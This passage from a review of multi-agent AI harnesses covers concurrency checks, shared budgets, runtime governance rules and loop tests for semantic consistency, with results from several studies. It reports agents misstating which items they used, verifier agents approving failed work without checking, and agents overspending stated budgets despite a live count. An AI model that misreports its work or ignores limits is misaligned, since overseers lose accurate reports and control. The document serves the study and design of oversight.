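Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and version checks caused 0.95 restarts. Both methods restored most of the correctness but lost the speed that running two agents at once was meant to provide.

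These workloads suit CoAgent because every pair of tasks contains a conflict. If agents rarely used the same facts, version checks would rarely force a restart and would add much less overhead. The tests used only two agents at a time, so they don't show how many notices a larger team would have to handle.

CoAgent's errors came from the models. In five of the 100 trials, the harness delivered the right notice but the agent misjudged whether it mattered. With so few trials, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but their proof of serializability assumes that agents always judge notices correctly. Unlike a deterministic version check, a notice leaves the final decision to a model, which may be acceptable for a canary deployment with no users yet but is less so for a payment.

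The paper's proof sketch also assumes that each agent would succeed on its own and that every tool correctly declares what it reads and writes. The second assumption rules out general command-line access, because the harness can't determine in advance what an arbitrary command will read or write. CoAgent instead has another agent build restricted tools as needed. That agent built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks. Agents using them solved 63 of the tasks, while agents with an ordinary command line solved 45. The researchers attribute the gain to the tools serving as a checklist of things to inspect, so it is not evidence for the concurrency method.

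### How can the harness tell what an agent read?

A version check can catch an out-of-date fact only if that fact is in the read set, the list of items the agent relied on. Agents don't keep this list reliably. *S-Bus* describes a server that builds it automatically by logging each item an agent fetches through ordinary web requests, along with the version returned. When the agent tries to save its work, the server checks whether any of those items has changed since the agent fetched it.

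In the paper's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then saves version 4, which specifies SQLite instead. Without a check, the first two would save a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database. They write to separate items, so neither save would overwrite anything. The S-Bus server rejects both saves, and the two agents read the new description and redo their work.

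In the main test, the log covered only 26.1% of the items that agents referred to in a single step. When the server kept the log for the whole session, coverage rose to 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. But agents often claimed to have used items they hadn't. A language model judged 32% of the claims false, and a human reviewer judged 49% false. After allowing for false claims, the paper puts the log's real coverage below 70%.

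A harness that assembles every context itself could simply count everything it put there as read. That would meet Heng's first condition for any fact that came through the harness. But it would also force agents to restart when items they had ignored changed, and such restarts made version checks slow in the CoAgent tests.

For the items it did record, S-Bus worked as intended. In a test where agents planned data systems, none of 638 saves was based on conflicting views of the shared items, compared with 590 of 639 with the checks off. Under heavy competition for the same items, S-Bus and two versions of the server built on the established databases PostgreSQL and Redis together rejected 427,308 conflicting saves and allowed no silent overwrites. S-Bus was no safer than the other two, so its contribution is the automatic log.

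Preventing conflicts didn't always improve the work. When each agent had its own item to write, the results were equally coherent whether the agents had read fresh or stale information. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, S-Bus made contradictions more common because it preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other. Every final text contained contradictions, compared with 85.6% when the last agent to save overwrote the others.

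### What is proved and what is only measured

For S-Bus, a proof-checking program confirmed that the method never drops a recorded read and never accepts a save when a recorded read is out of date. The proof relies on one unproved technical assumption and covers an abstract description of the method, not the server's actual code. It also doesn't cover reads that the log missed or whether the agents' work makes sense. The rates above are measurements, not results of the proof.

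Khan's later paper, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), defines four ways in which a change can undermine an agent's work. In "stale generation", a value changes while the model is writing its response. For example, a travel agent may read a date of 14 June and book a flight for that day, even though the user has since moved the trip to 21 June. The other three occur when the available tools change before the agent acts, when another agent withdraws work that the agent has built on, and when tool calls take effect in the wrong order.

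A checking program confirmed 274 statements about the software, including that Khan's detectors flag exactly the recorded runs that meet one of the formal definitions. It also confirmed that three programs prevent stale generation, one by locking and two by checking for changes at the commit. One of the two that check for changes prevents it only if every operation writes something. That program skipped the check for operations that only read, and in one workload it missed 3% of cases.

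The proofs assume that what a model has read fully determines its output. Ordinary language models don't meet this assumption, since their outputs differ between repeated runs. Khan accepts this limit and recommends using the detector only as a screening tool when outputs vary.

Khan also measured how often stale generation occurred in 300 sessions with GPT-4o. The rates were 1%, 35% and 100% in three workloads, but Khan designed the first and last to be extreme, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Using the project's own test, Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, a released agent application from ByteDance.

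Prevention added less overhead in Khan's tests than in the CoAgent tests. Checking at the commit added about 8% to token use in one workload and had no clear effect in the others. Locking raised costs by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the difference is probably due to how much work has to be repeated after a failed check. Khan's programs protect one cycle of reading, generating and writing, so a failed check wastes one response. In the CoAgent tests, it wasted everything the agent had done on the task. Shorter cycles leave less work to repeat, but the check doesn't catch changes to a fact that the agent read in an earlier cycle and still relies on.

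### Changes that ordinary checks miss

Heng tested a harness with a full read set on τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a phone problem. The customer controls the phone and the agent controls the phone company's records, so either can change something that the other depends on. Of the benchmark's 114 tasks, 97 start with settings in both the phone and the company's records.

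Heng took seven of these tasks and made 12 variants in which something changed partway through. In some, a fact in the company's records changed after the agent had read it. In others, an action stopped being allowed during the conversation, or something silently undid a change the agent had made. Including controls on the unaltered tasks, there were 222 runs, all with gpt-6-sol as the agent's model.

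One arrangement had no checks, and another tested three company rules against the current records before each change. The full harness also checked the versions of everything the agent had read, and sent one notice if a completed change was no longer in force. The table shows how often the targeted failure occurred, with the benchmark's average score in brackets.

| What changed | No checks | Ordinary checks | Full harness |
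|---|---|---|---|
| The action broke a current rule | 14 of 34 (0.63) | 0 of 35 (0.86) | 0 of 34 (0.86) |
| A fact the agent had read | 10 of 10 (0.70) | 10 of 10 (1.00) | 0 of 10 (1.00) |
| The agent's completed change | 15 of 15 (0.00) | 14 of 15 (0.07) | 0 of 15 (1.00) |

The first row covers seven variants in which Heng correctly predicted that ordinary checks would be enough. Two of the variants make the test weaker, because the agent re-read the changed fact without prompting. In a third, the scoring rule was too narrow for any run to pass, so neither set of checks scored above 0.86.

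Ordinary checks missed every stale read, because each action was still allowed under the current rules. The benchmark gave those runs full marks, so they count as failures only under Heng's requirement that an agent's information be current. This row therefore shows that the harness enforces that requirement, but it doesn't show that customers were worse off without it.

The results for undone changes are stronger evidence because they appear in the benchmark's own score. Without a notice, the agent treated the job as finished. With one, it redid the change in all 15 runs, although the harness did not force it to. Heng notes that any program that kept checking for the intended result would have worked equally well. The harness rejected no correct actions in the controls. But the experiment covered only 12 variants with one model, and Heng introduced every failure deliberately, so it does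 not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

### When the value stays the same

A fact can go out of date even if its value doesn't change. Heng shows this with a small simulation that uses no language model. Eight sources each feed three results, and each result records its provenance, which is the revision of the source it came from. Before the results are committed, the simulation reissues one source as a new revision with the same value.

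Checks on current values accepted the outdated results in all eight test cases. A method that determined during planning which results were affected, before the new revision appeared, did the same. Heng's harness and a conventional dependency tracker, which both rechecked provenance at commit time, accepted no outdated results. Because the test used eight constructed cases, it confirms only that the mechanisms work as designed.

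Whether the harness should reject such results depends on what a new revision means. If an engineer reissues the bracket drawing after a safety review without changing any measurements, the workshop may want every quote to cite the reviewed version. If the engineer only corrected a spelling mistake, rejecting the quotes creates needless work.

A document can also become invalid without changing. In *When AI Agents Commit*, He and Yu (2026) describe an agent that checks a supplier's certificate before placing an order. If the issuer revokes the certificate between the agent's check and its order, the stored file is still identical, so a check on its contents passes. Similarly, a manager can withdraw an approval, or the company can change its spending policy. The database may not detect a conflict, because these facts are kept elsewhere.

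He and Yu propose two levels of protection. Under the strict one, everything the agent relied on must be unchanged and valid when the action takes effect. Under the weaker one, the harness accepts an action after a change if fixed rules confirm that the action is valid under current facts and policy. Suppose the workshop's balance falls from $500 to $490 while the agent prepares a $480 order. The strict level rejects the order because the balance has changed, while the weaker one accepts it because the balance still covers the order. The weaker level saves the agent from starting again and leaves the decision to program code, but someone has to write a rule that covers everything relevant to the order.

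Both levels need the outside facts to stay valid until the commit is complete, so whoever issues certificates or approvals has to cooperate. In He and Yu's own tests, a prototype stopped every problem they introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commit, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to run.

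## Is it enough to show every agent the same facts?

The workshop's ordering agent may have the current drawing, a valid quote and an up-to-date balance, and still overspend. It may put finishing the job ahead of the spending limit, or another agent may spend the same money a moment later.

The workshop can guard against overspending in three ways, each stronger than the last. It can tell the agents the rule by writing "stay within $500" in their instructions. It can show them the live facts the rule depends on, in this case the remaining balance. Or it can have the harness block any order that would exceed the limit. Only blocking orders makes overspending impossible, but it can also stop useful work, so it matters how well the weaker safeguards work.

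### How far do instructions go?

Instructions can improve the way agents handle facts. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. Each agent saw part of the puzzle, and the two parts together contained everything needed to solve it. Across the 11 models tested, two copies of a model scored on average 28% lower than one copy that saw the whole puzzle.

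The agents had more trouble working together than combining information. A single agent that received both partial views kept 93% to 99% of its score. In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that neither view contained, didn't ask for information they lacked, didn't combine the two views, or accepted an answer without rechecking it. In one maze, an agent wrote out a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

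The researchers then added four rules to the agents' instructions:

- **Cite:** give a source for every value or position, either your own view or a numbered message from your partner.
- **Ask:** put one specific question to your partner before making claims about things your partner may know better.
- **Combine:** write out the facts from both views before proposing an answer.
- **Recheck:** redo the calculation before accepting an answer, because "I agree" is not enough.

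Together, the four rules closed about 38% of the gap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. The figure was about 10% without the recheck rule, 18% without the ask rule, and 36% without the combine rule. The confidence intervals for these figures overlap, so the ranking of the rules is tentative. The size of the gain is also uncertain. The average rise was 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main comparison, but the rise was only 0.037 in a comparison of conversation lengths over 31 tasks.

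Most of the gap therefore remained, even though following these rules didn't conflict with the task. A harness could go further by rejecting any answer submitted without a combined statement of the facts. In the evacuation tasks described earlier, forcing agents to disclose their facts worked far better than instructing them to share.

Instructions were less effective at limiting token use. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 136 program-repair tasks and ran each four times under each condition. With no stated budget, 136 of the 544 runs reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. When the instructions stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced it, 121 runs still reached the ceiling, more than 20 times the stated budget. Average use fell only from 10,088 to 9,281 tokens.

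Those agents had no running count, so they may not have known how much they had used. But when the harness enforced the cap, neither adding a count of the remaining tokens to each turn nor telling the agents about the cap brought a clear benefit. Agents solved 57.9% of tasks when given a sentence about the cap and 60.7% when given an unrelated sentence of similar length. The unrelated sentence raised success by 7.2 percentage points over no sentence, so a test of any instruction needs an unrelated sentence as a control.

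Telling agents their roles also differs from enforcing those roles. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose roles existed only in their prompts with teams whose roles the operating system enforced. The planner reads the full requirements, the executor edits the files, and the verifier judges the result. Across 400 valid runs, which also included a third arrangement, the verifier's attempts to edit the executor's code fell from 256 with prompts alone to 72 with enforcement. The enforced teams also had separate message histories, which may explain some of the drop. Enforcement kept the roles apart, which matters if the workshop needs an independent approval, but the share of tasks passed did not differ significantly.

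### Which checks can a harness run, and when?

A refusal needs a rule that program code can apply. Besides the schema and version checks described earlier, a harness can use four kinds, which differ in how much they need to know:

| Kind of check | Workshop example | What the code needs to know | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Only the approval agent may approve quotes | The agent and the type of action | Before the agent starts, or when it requests the action |
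| Precondition | An order needs an approved quote | The proposal and the current record | Just before the action |
| Invariant | All orders together stay within $500 | The record as it would be after the action | At the commit, in one step with the change |
| Rule about the sequence | No email to suppliers after reading a rival's quote, unless a person approves | What has happened so far | Before each action |

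Permissions are the simplest check because the harness can enforce them by not giving an agent the tools it isn't allowed to use. But they don't depend on circumstances, so an agent with permission to read the customer database and send email could leak the customer list.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this kind of example to argue for rules about whole sequences of actions. Reading a database is harmless, and so is sending an email, but doing one after the other could leak data. A check that looks at either step alone can't detect this.

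They write such a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record of relevant facts about all the agents. The function is deterministic and returns the probability that the action would break the rule. A permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt is not such a function, because it makes a bad action less likely but doesn't evaluate any action.

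The shared record Σ is necessary when a violation involves more than one agent. Suppose a bank has an information barrier between its advisers and its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential plans for a deal, then asks a trading agent for help with a calculation. Each agent acted within its permissions, so we can tell that information may have crossed the barrier only from a record that covers both.

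The harness can keep a short summary of the history instead of rereading all of it before every action. The summary might record whether a person has approved the task, the highest sensitivity level of any data read so far, and how many steps the agent has taken. With that summary, most practical rules give a yes or no answer.

Graded scores are harder to use. If several rules each return a probability, Kaptein and colleagues combine them as

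v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If ten rules each return 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the harness might block an action even though every rule gave it a low score. The paper lists this as an open problem, along with the lack of data to show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, and two of its three authors have ties to Kyvvu, a company that builds such a system.

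A check can prevent a violation only if it runs before the action. A program that receives logs afterward can raise an alarm, which may be all a company can do when someone else runs the agent. If the checking program fails, the harness has to block actions until it recovers, or compliance is no longer guaranteed. The harness also has to confine any code an agent writes and runs, because that code may reach a tool by a route the harness doesn't monitor. *SARC*, a related design from 2026, adds a queue for referring decisions to people, which accounts for how long an action stays reversible.

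### Why does a shared budget need an owner?

Suppose two agents share a budget of 10 units and have spent nothing. Each proposes to spend 6, which is valid on its own because 6 is less than 10, but together they spend 12.

Both agents did their arithmetic correctly. Checking their own spending more carefully wouldn't have helped, because neither agent's account includes the total. Heng proves that this can happen with any budget B of at least one unit and any team of two or more agents. Starting from zero, two agents can each validly spend all of B, for a total of 2B.

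Showing agents a live spending total helps only if they check it at the right moment and act on it. Two agents can both read "nothing spent" before either spends, then exceed the limit together. A rule such as a spending limit needs an owner, which is a component that holds all the state the rule depends on and can refuse actions that break it. A manager agent that only receives summaries from the others can't be the owner because it doesn't hold that state.

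A central ledger is the most direct kind of owner. It records every spend and checks each new one against the total. In the example, it accepts the first spend of 6, leaving 4, and rejects the second. As with any commit, it has to check and record each spend in one step.

The alternative is to divide the budget into quotas in advance. If agent i has a quota Bᵢ and spends sᵢ, then

sᵢ ≤ Bᵢ for every agent, and B₁ + B₂ + … = B,

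so total spending can't exceed B. The harness can then check each agent separately, without consulting a shared total. The price is flexibility. With quotas of 5 each, the harness refuses both spends of 6 and leaves all 10 units unused, while the ledger would have allowed one of them. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) makes the same point about fixed divisions of work between agents: they help to enforce a budget but may not use it efficiently.

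*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives independent evidence that ownership matters outside TeamBench. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets from public bug reports on 21 agent frameworks between 2023 and 2026. In one recurring pattern, an agent hands work to several others that share one budget. When Khan reproduced this pattern with agents running simultaneously and no lock on the shared counter, they overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent with any of three correct alternatives, including an ordinary counter with a lock. The collection shows that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, since Khan looked only for failures.

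Khan's own program prevents the error earlier. It uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it again after handing it over. A developer who makes this mistake can't run the program. The locked counter protected the budget equally well in the tests, but it relies on every developer remembering to use the lock.

*Concordat* (2026), a system for connecting agents, also divides budgets when one agent hands work to another. The new agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's, so the two can't spend the same money. But an early version accepted negative amounts, so giving another agent an allowance of −$100 would have added $100 to the giver's own. An owner written in ordinary code behaves predictably even when the code is wrong, so this one would have repeated the mistake every time until the developers fixed it in the next version.

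### What happened when TeamBench agents shared a budget?

Heng tested these safeguards on three hard TeamBench tasks, using OpenAI's gpt-6-sol at medium reasoning effort for every agent. One task limited the whole team to 20 command runs. Another involved writing tests from a specification, and the third was a control task in which computers have to elect a leader.

The first attempt failed. In 27 runs, a guard on the budget made no difference, and ordinary and guarded teams each fully passed one run in nine. Heng checked the set-up afterwards and found that the parts of the experiment measured different things. The task generator set limits from 15 to 30, while the grader always used 20. The guard worked as coded, but it checked an internal ledger that the task already kept within bounds, not the number of commands that the grader limited. The teams had issued between 22 and 67 commands.

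Heng then fixed the limit at 20 calls to the tool that runs commands, added up across the team, and made the guard and the grader count the same calls. A second set of 60 runs compared an ordinary team, a team that could see the live count, a team with a ledger that refused further calls, and a single agent. A third set of 15 runs tested other ways to protect the budget, including quotas. Each arrangement had five runs on the budgeted task:

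| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Calls per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Live count shown | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| Ledger that refused further calls | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

The zeros were guaranteed because the code would not run a 21st call. The live count result is more informative. The count cut the median number of calls from 70 to 29, so the agents responded to it, but most teams still exceeded the limit. When Heng repeated the test with a live counter in the third set, four of five runs exceeded the limit.

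Bad timing probably doesn't explain all of this. If three agents checked the count before every call and stopped at 20, simultaneous calls could take them only slightly past the limit. A median of 29 suggests that agents either didn't check often enough or saw the limit and carried on. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that five frontier agents, tested across four environments, were consistently too optimistic about their budgets and kept using them on tasks they were unlikely to finish. A notice worked better in the phone-company tests described earlier, perhaps because it helped the agent finish its job, whereas a budget can stop it from finishing.

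Refusing calls did not lower the teams' scores. On the budgeted task, the team with the ledger had an average partial score of 0.874, compared with 0.860 for the ordinary team, which made about three times as many calls. The harness refused between 1 and 32 extra calls per run, and these would apparently have added little.

With quotas, the average was 0.960, and four of five runs passed completely, compared with two of five for the ledger. This doesn't show that quotas are better, because the ledger runs also used a strict sign-off rule, which Heng switched off for the quota runs. A more cautious guard, which refused any call that would leave fewer than five, also prevented overspending but left part of the budget unused.

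The single agent, with a matching budget, never went over the limit. Its average score across all three tasks was 0.873, slightly higher than any team's in that set of runs. Heng includes it only as a reference because it differed from the teams in more than one way, but using a single agent does avoid the need to share a budget.

The evidence comes from five runs per arrangement on one budgeted task, with one model. These runs show that a live count can fail, but not how often it would fail in other work. A stronger model, or one trained to respect limits, might need fewer refusals. But if the workshop required a guarantee, it would still need the ledger.

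### When does a refusal do harm?

A hard check can block useful actions. In Heng's results, the TeamBench scores held up, and the harness in the phone-company tests rejected no correct actions in the unaltered tasks. In the program-repair experiment, however, the share of tasks solved fell from 73.5% to 53.5% when Nabi and colleagues enforced the cap of 1,532 tokens without mentioning it, and 253 of the 544 runs ended because they had reached the cap. The cap also cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

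Both results can occur when the code enforces the limit correctly. The TeamBench teams were wasting calls, so a limit of 20 did them little harm. The repair agents' cap allowed only about two attempts, and some tasks needed more. A designer therefore has to test whether the limit is set at the right level as well as whether the code enforces it.

Limits on model use have another drawback, because nobody knows the exact price of a model's answer before it arrives. To guarantee that a call stays within budget, Khan's program sets aside a cautious estimate before the call and returns what the call doesn't use. The default estimate averaged about six times the real cost, so the program may refuse a call that the budget could cover. Counting the input tokens exactly brought the estimate close to the real cost but added about one to two seconds per call. Even a cautious estimate can be too low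 for reasoning models, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

Rules can also become outdated. In Heng's simulated purchasing projects, described earlier, outdated rules let invalid purchases through and missing fields blocked valid ones, each in 185 of the 200 projects. A simple fallback, giving the checker every field as soon as a rule changed, avoided both kinds of error. However, it cost 76% as much as using all fields throughout, far more than the method that searched for the fields it needed. Neither approach helps unless the harness is notified of the rule change.

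Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and comparing the results with a sample of past runs, before letting it block anything. The workshop could then find out, for example, that a new requirement for two quotes would have stopped every urgent repair last month. Such a trial might also have revealed that Heng's first TeamBench guard counted the wrong quantity. Kaptein and colleagues also suggest storing the version of the rules with every decision.

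Some goals are hard to write as rules. A budget can limit an agent's resources without ensuring that the agent uses them well. *R³-Bench* (2026) describes a coding agent with ten actions to divide among six problems. The agent acknowledged the limit at the start, then used all ten actions on one problem, fixing one error after another, and solved nothing. A better division could have solved four problems with eight actions. The agent broke no rule, so checking its actions against a ledger would not have stopped it.

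The usual check is to have another model judge the work, but that judge can be weak. When TeamBench verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed the automatic grader, they approved it 49% of the time. If the many missing verdicts count as rejections, the figure falls to 22%. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was done. In a separate comparison using one model, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. The verifiers in these tests were small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so stronger ones may do better.

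Code can support such a judgement without replacing it. In Heng's TeamBench runs, the harness accepted a sign-off only if the verifier had approved the work and the task's visible check had passed again. On the test-writing task, bad sign-offs occurred in all five runs with an ordinary team and in two of five with this rule. In those two runs, both the verifier model and the code approved the work, probably because the visible check covered only part of what the task required.

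## What if agents share the data but not its meaning?

Suppose a quote in the workshop's shared record gives a delivery time of 10 days without specifying working days or calendar days. The pricing agent assumes working days and the ordering agent assumes calendar days, so they expect the brackets on different dates. Yet the value is current, fits the schema and breaks no rule.

The term for this in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is semantic divergence: organisations use the same field names, status flags and units with different operational meanings. TechRadar's *Why AI agents misread data across company boundaries* gives an example from Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track requests and faults. Both have a field called "Priority". If an agent assumes that the two fields mean the same thing and copies values across, a Priority 1 incident can miss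 its promised response time while the agent reports that someone is dealing with it. The opposite also happens, since "Pending" in one system may mean the same as "Waiting on external" in the other. (The article's author runs Exalate, which sells software for connecting such systems, and gives no data.)

The consultancy Thoughtworks, another interested party, describes a similar mistake in *How data agents fail and why its a context problem*. A user asked how often members of Medicare Advantage, one branch of the US Medicare programme, returned to hospital within 30 days. One database used the name "MedicareAdvantage" and another used "Advantage". To reconcile them, the agent used the one label they shared, "Medicare", which also covers people in the other branch. The query ran without an error and returned a plausible rate for the wrong group of people.

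### Why a common identifier is not enough

Giving everything a common identifier may not solve this problem, because an agent can attach the identifier to the wrong thing. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test in which two customers of a simulated shop matched the same lookup. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and disclosed that customer's data. Showing the agents every match reduced both harms. A lookup that took the user's street and checked it on the server prevented both, provided the user told the truth.

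A correct identifier can show that three agents all mean the same beam, B7, but not how to convert one agent's measurements into another's. Heng argues that common identifiers record whether two descriptions are equivalent but discard the translation between them, which is where a mistake may be.

### How one metre becomes 1.016 metres

In Heng's example, a design agent records the beam's length in metres, a fabrication agent in millimetres and a cost agent in inches. There are 25.4 millimetres in an inch, but one of the conversions uses 25:

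| Conversion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metres to millimetres | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 mm |
| Millimetres to inches | 1,000 ÷ 25 | 40 in |
| Inches to metres | 40 × 0.0254 | 1.016 m |

The correct length is 39.37 inches, so 40 looks reasonable. The fabrication and cost agents could test their conversion in both directions and still miss the mistake, because 1,000 ÷ 25 is 40 and 40 × 25 is 1,000. The error appears only when the length has passed through all the agents and returned to where it started, because it no longer matches the original.

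Under the loop test, a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when following the translations around any loop returns the starting value. If all the records describe one beam, each translation only changes how that beam is described, so a complete loop must end where it began. Conversely, if every loop returns the starting value, translating a value from one agent to another gives the same result by every route. The system can then work out all the records from any one of them without contradiction.

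A network can contain a huge number of loops, but the harness doesn't have to test each one. It first picks enough connections to link all the agents without forming a loop, and carries a value along them. It then checks each remaining connection against the values at its two ends. The number of checks is

connections − agents + separate groups,

where a separate group is a set of agents with no connection to the rest. The three beam agents need 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 check. Four agents that all translate for one another have six connections and seven possible loops, but need only 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 checks.

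A failed check shows that some conversion on the loop is wrong, but not which one. To find it, someone has to test each conversion against a known value.

The loop test also works when there is no correct answer to compare with. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 language models to edit real documents and then reverse each edit, for example by splitting a ledger into one file per expense category and merging the files again. After ten such round trips, three of the leading models of early 2026 had lost an average of 25% of the content. Python code was the only one of 52 fields in which most models kept at least 98% of the content. It is therefore safer to use program code for conversions that follow a fixed rule, such as those between units.

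### When is it enough to check each pair?

Conflicts can also arise between agents' requirements. Suppose one agent chooses the material for a bracket, another for a plate and a third for a set of bolts, and each can choose steel or aluminium. The bracket and plate agents agree that their parts must be the same material, and so do the plate and bolt agents. But the bracket and bolt agents agree that their parts must be different materials.

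Each pair can satisfy its own rule, and each rule alone allows either metal for either part, so comparing the options finds no mismatch. But the first two rules together require all three parts to be the same metal, which the third forbids. A person who reviewed each agreement separately would approve all three.

The contradiction stays hidden only while agents are comparing possible metals. Once each agent has committed to a metal, at least one rule must fail, and a check of their choices will find the failure. The workshop could therefore ask agents to commit early, but they often exchange plans and ranges because they aren't ready to do so.

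Whether pairwise checks are enough depends on the shape of the network. Heng uses a result from the early 1980s, when database researchers proved that if the overlaps between agents form a tree, meaning they contain no loop, local requirements that agree pair by pair always fit together as a whole. When a planner hands work to a coder, who hands it to a tester, the overlaps form a tree. If the tester also settles some requirements directly with the planner, the overlaps form a loop, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, reaches the same conclusion and notes that each independent loop adds one way for pairwise agreement to fail.

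Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general. If ten agents form a ring in which nine neighbouring pairs must match and one must differ, any nine of these rules can hold together, but not all ten. Some requirements are easier. For example, if several agents are each free for one unbroken period and every two of those periods overlap, there is a time when all of them are free.

Mishra (2026), in *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability*, makes a related argument about agents that combine evidence from different settings. Such evidence can conflict even when each piece is sound. For example, one trial may compare drug A with drug B, another B with C, and a third A with C. The direct comparison of A and C may disagree with the one implied by the other two trials, so an agent's answer would depend on which comparison it used. Medical researchers have long tested for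 this problem when they combine trials. Mishra proves that consistency checks on single settings, pairs or overlapping triples can't detect some of these conflicts.

Mishra proposes that the agent decline to answer and collect data on narrower groups of patients or customers, because a loop that doesn't close may mean that one category mixes people who respond differently. In simulations, declining on this basis cut harmful errors by three to four percentage points compared with the best alternative, when both methods answered 75% of questions. Mishra built the link between such conflicts and error into those simulations, so they offer little evidence about real data.

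### What changes with a central coordinator?

A coordinator that holds the shared fields can turn a loop into a star. In the beam example, it would store one authoritative length in millimetres, and each agent would convert only to and from that record. With four participants and three connections, the number of loops to check is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Heng offers this as a reason why teams organised around a hub often work. But if the coordinator only receives summaries while the agents still settle details among themselves, the loops remain.

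A star network prevents contradictions between agents, but it also removes the comparison that exposed the wrong conversion. If the cost agent still divides by 25, it reads the coordinator's 1,000 millimetres as 40 inches and prices 1.6% too much steel. When it converts 40 inches back with the same factor, it gets 1,000 millimetres, so its record appears to match the coordinator's, and no other record in the network conflicts with it. Each conversion in a star network therefore needs its own test against a known value.

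*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows how agents can work together smoothly without sharing meanings. The agents were simple learning programs, not language models. One agent saw a red or green light and sent a signal, and the other opened or closed a switch in response. Both received the same reward, but neither saw what the other saw or did. The agents took turns in the two roles, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

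Pairs of agents always learned to coordinate perfectly, but in about half the rounds the receiver responded to a signal differently from how the sender would have. One agent might use a signal for red while the other used it for green, and each had learned how to respond to the other. When a third agent joined, average reward fell from 1.00 to 0.62 after 100 rounds and had recovered only to 0.80 after 10,000.

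When three agents could all interact from the start, their meanings matched in 98% of rounds. In a small star network, where two of the agents interacted only with the third, meanings matched only half the time, although the agents still coordinated almost perfectly. The set-up was extreme compared with language models, which start with a common language and can ask each other questions. Still, the result shows that successful teamwork is weak evidence of shared definitions, and that mismatched definitions may become apparent only when agents start working with a new partner.

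### Do hidden conflicts occur in practice?

Heng first tested the loop check on 1,800 small artificial networks. Each connection had a label showing whether its two agents used the same convention or opposite ones, as with the matching and differing metals. In 600 of the networks, Heng reversed one label on a loop.

| What the check covered | Reversed statements caught |
|---|---|
| Single agents, pairs of agents or common identifiers | 0% |
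| All loops of up to three connections | 18.3% |
| All loops of up to four connections | 43.8% |
| All loops of up to six connections | 66.2% |
| Randomly chosen loops | 94.5% |
| One check per independent loop | 100% |

The first and last rows follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the code works. The rows between them are more useful to a designer. Checking only short loops missed a third of the errors even at six connections, and checking random loops caught only 76.7% of them on the hardest network.

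Heng looked for conflicts that nobody had planted in a public contest in matching ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of the things in a subject and how they relate. Programs in the contest compare seven ontologies about academic conferences, two at a time, and link terms they classify as equivalent. Heng searched for chains of links that start at a term in one ontology, pass through others, and end at a different term in the original ontology. A typical chain made "Author" and "Author_of_paper" equivalent, although the second is a narrower category.

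Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained such a collision that no check on a single pair of ontologies could reveal (95% confidence interval 37% to 65%). In 2025, the networks from five of the seven programs did too. These figures come from the real output of matching programs, not teams of agents. They also depend on Heng's rule that two terms in one ontology never mean the same thing. Links on the colliding chains were missing from the contest's reference answers more often than other links, which suggests that many are mistakes, though the reference answers are incomplete.

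Heng then gave the same kind of work to agents running gpt-6-sol. Each of 40 tasks contained a collision that pairwise checks would miss, and the agents had to decide which of the proposed links to keep. In one arrangement, one agent saw all the links. In the others, a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies and the harness merged the results. Accuracy was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that both wrong and missing links lower.

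| Arrangement | Tasks with a hidden collision left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Split views, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, each pair checked | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Split views, whole network checked | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The check on pairs never raised an alarm. The check on the whole network found all nine collisions and raised no false alarms on 20 further tasks without a collision. The 40 tasks all started with a collision, so nine in 40 is not an estimate of how often split views cause trouble in ordinary work.

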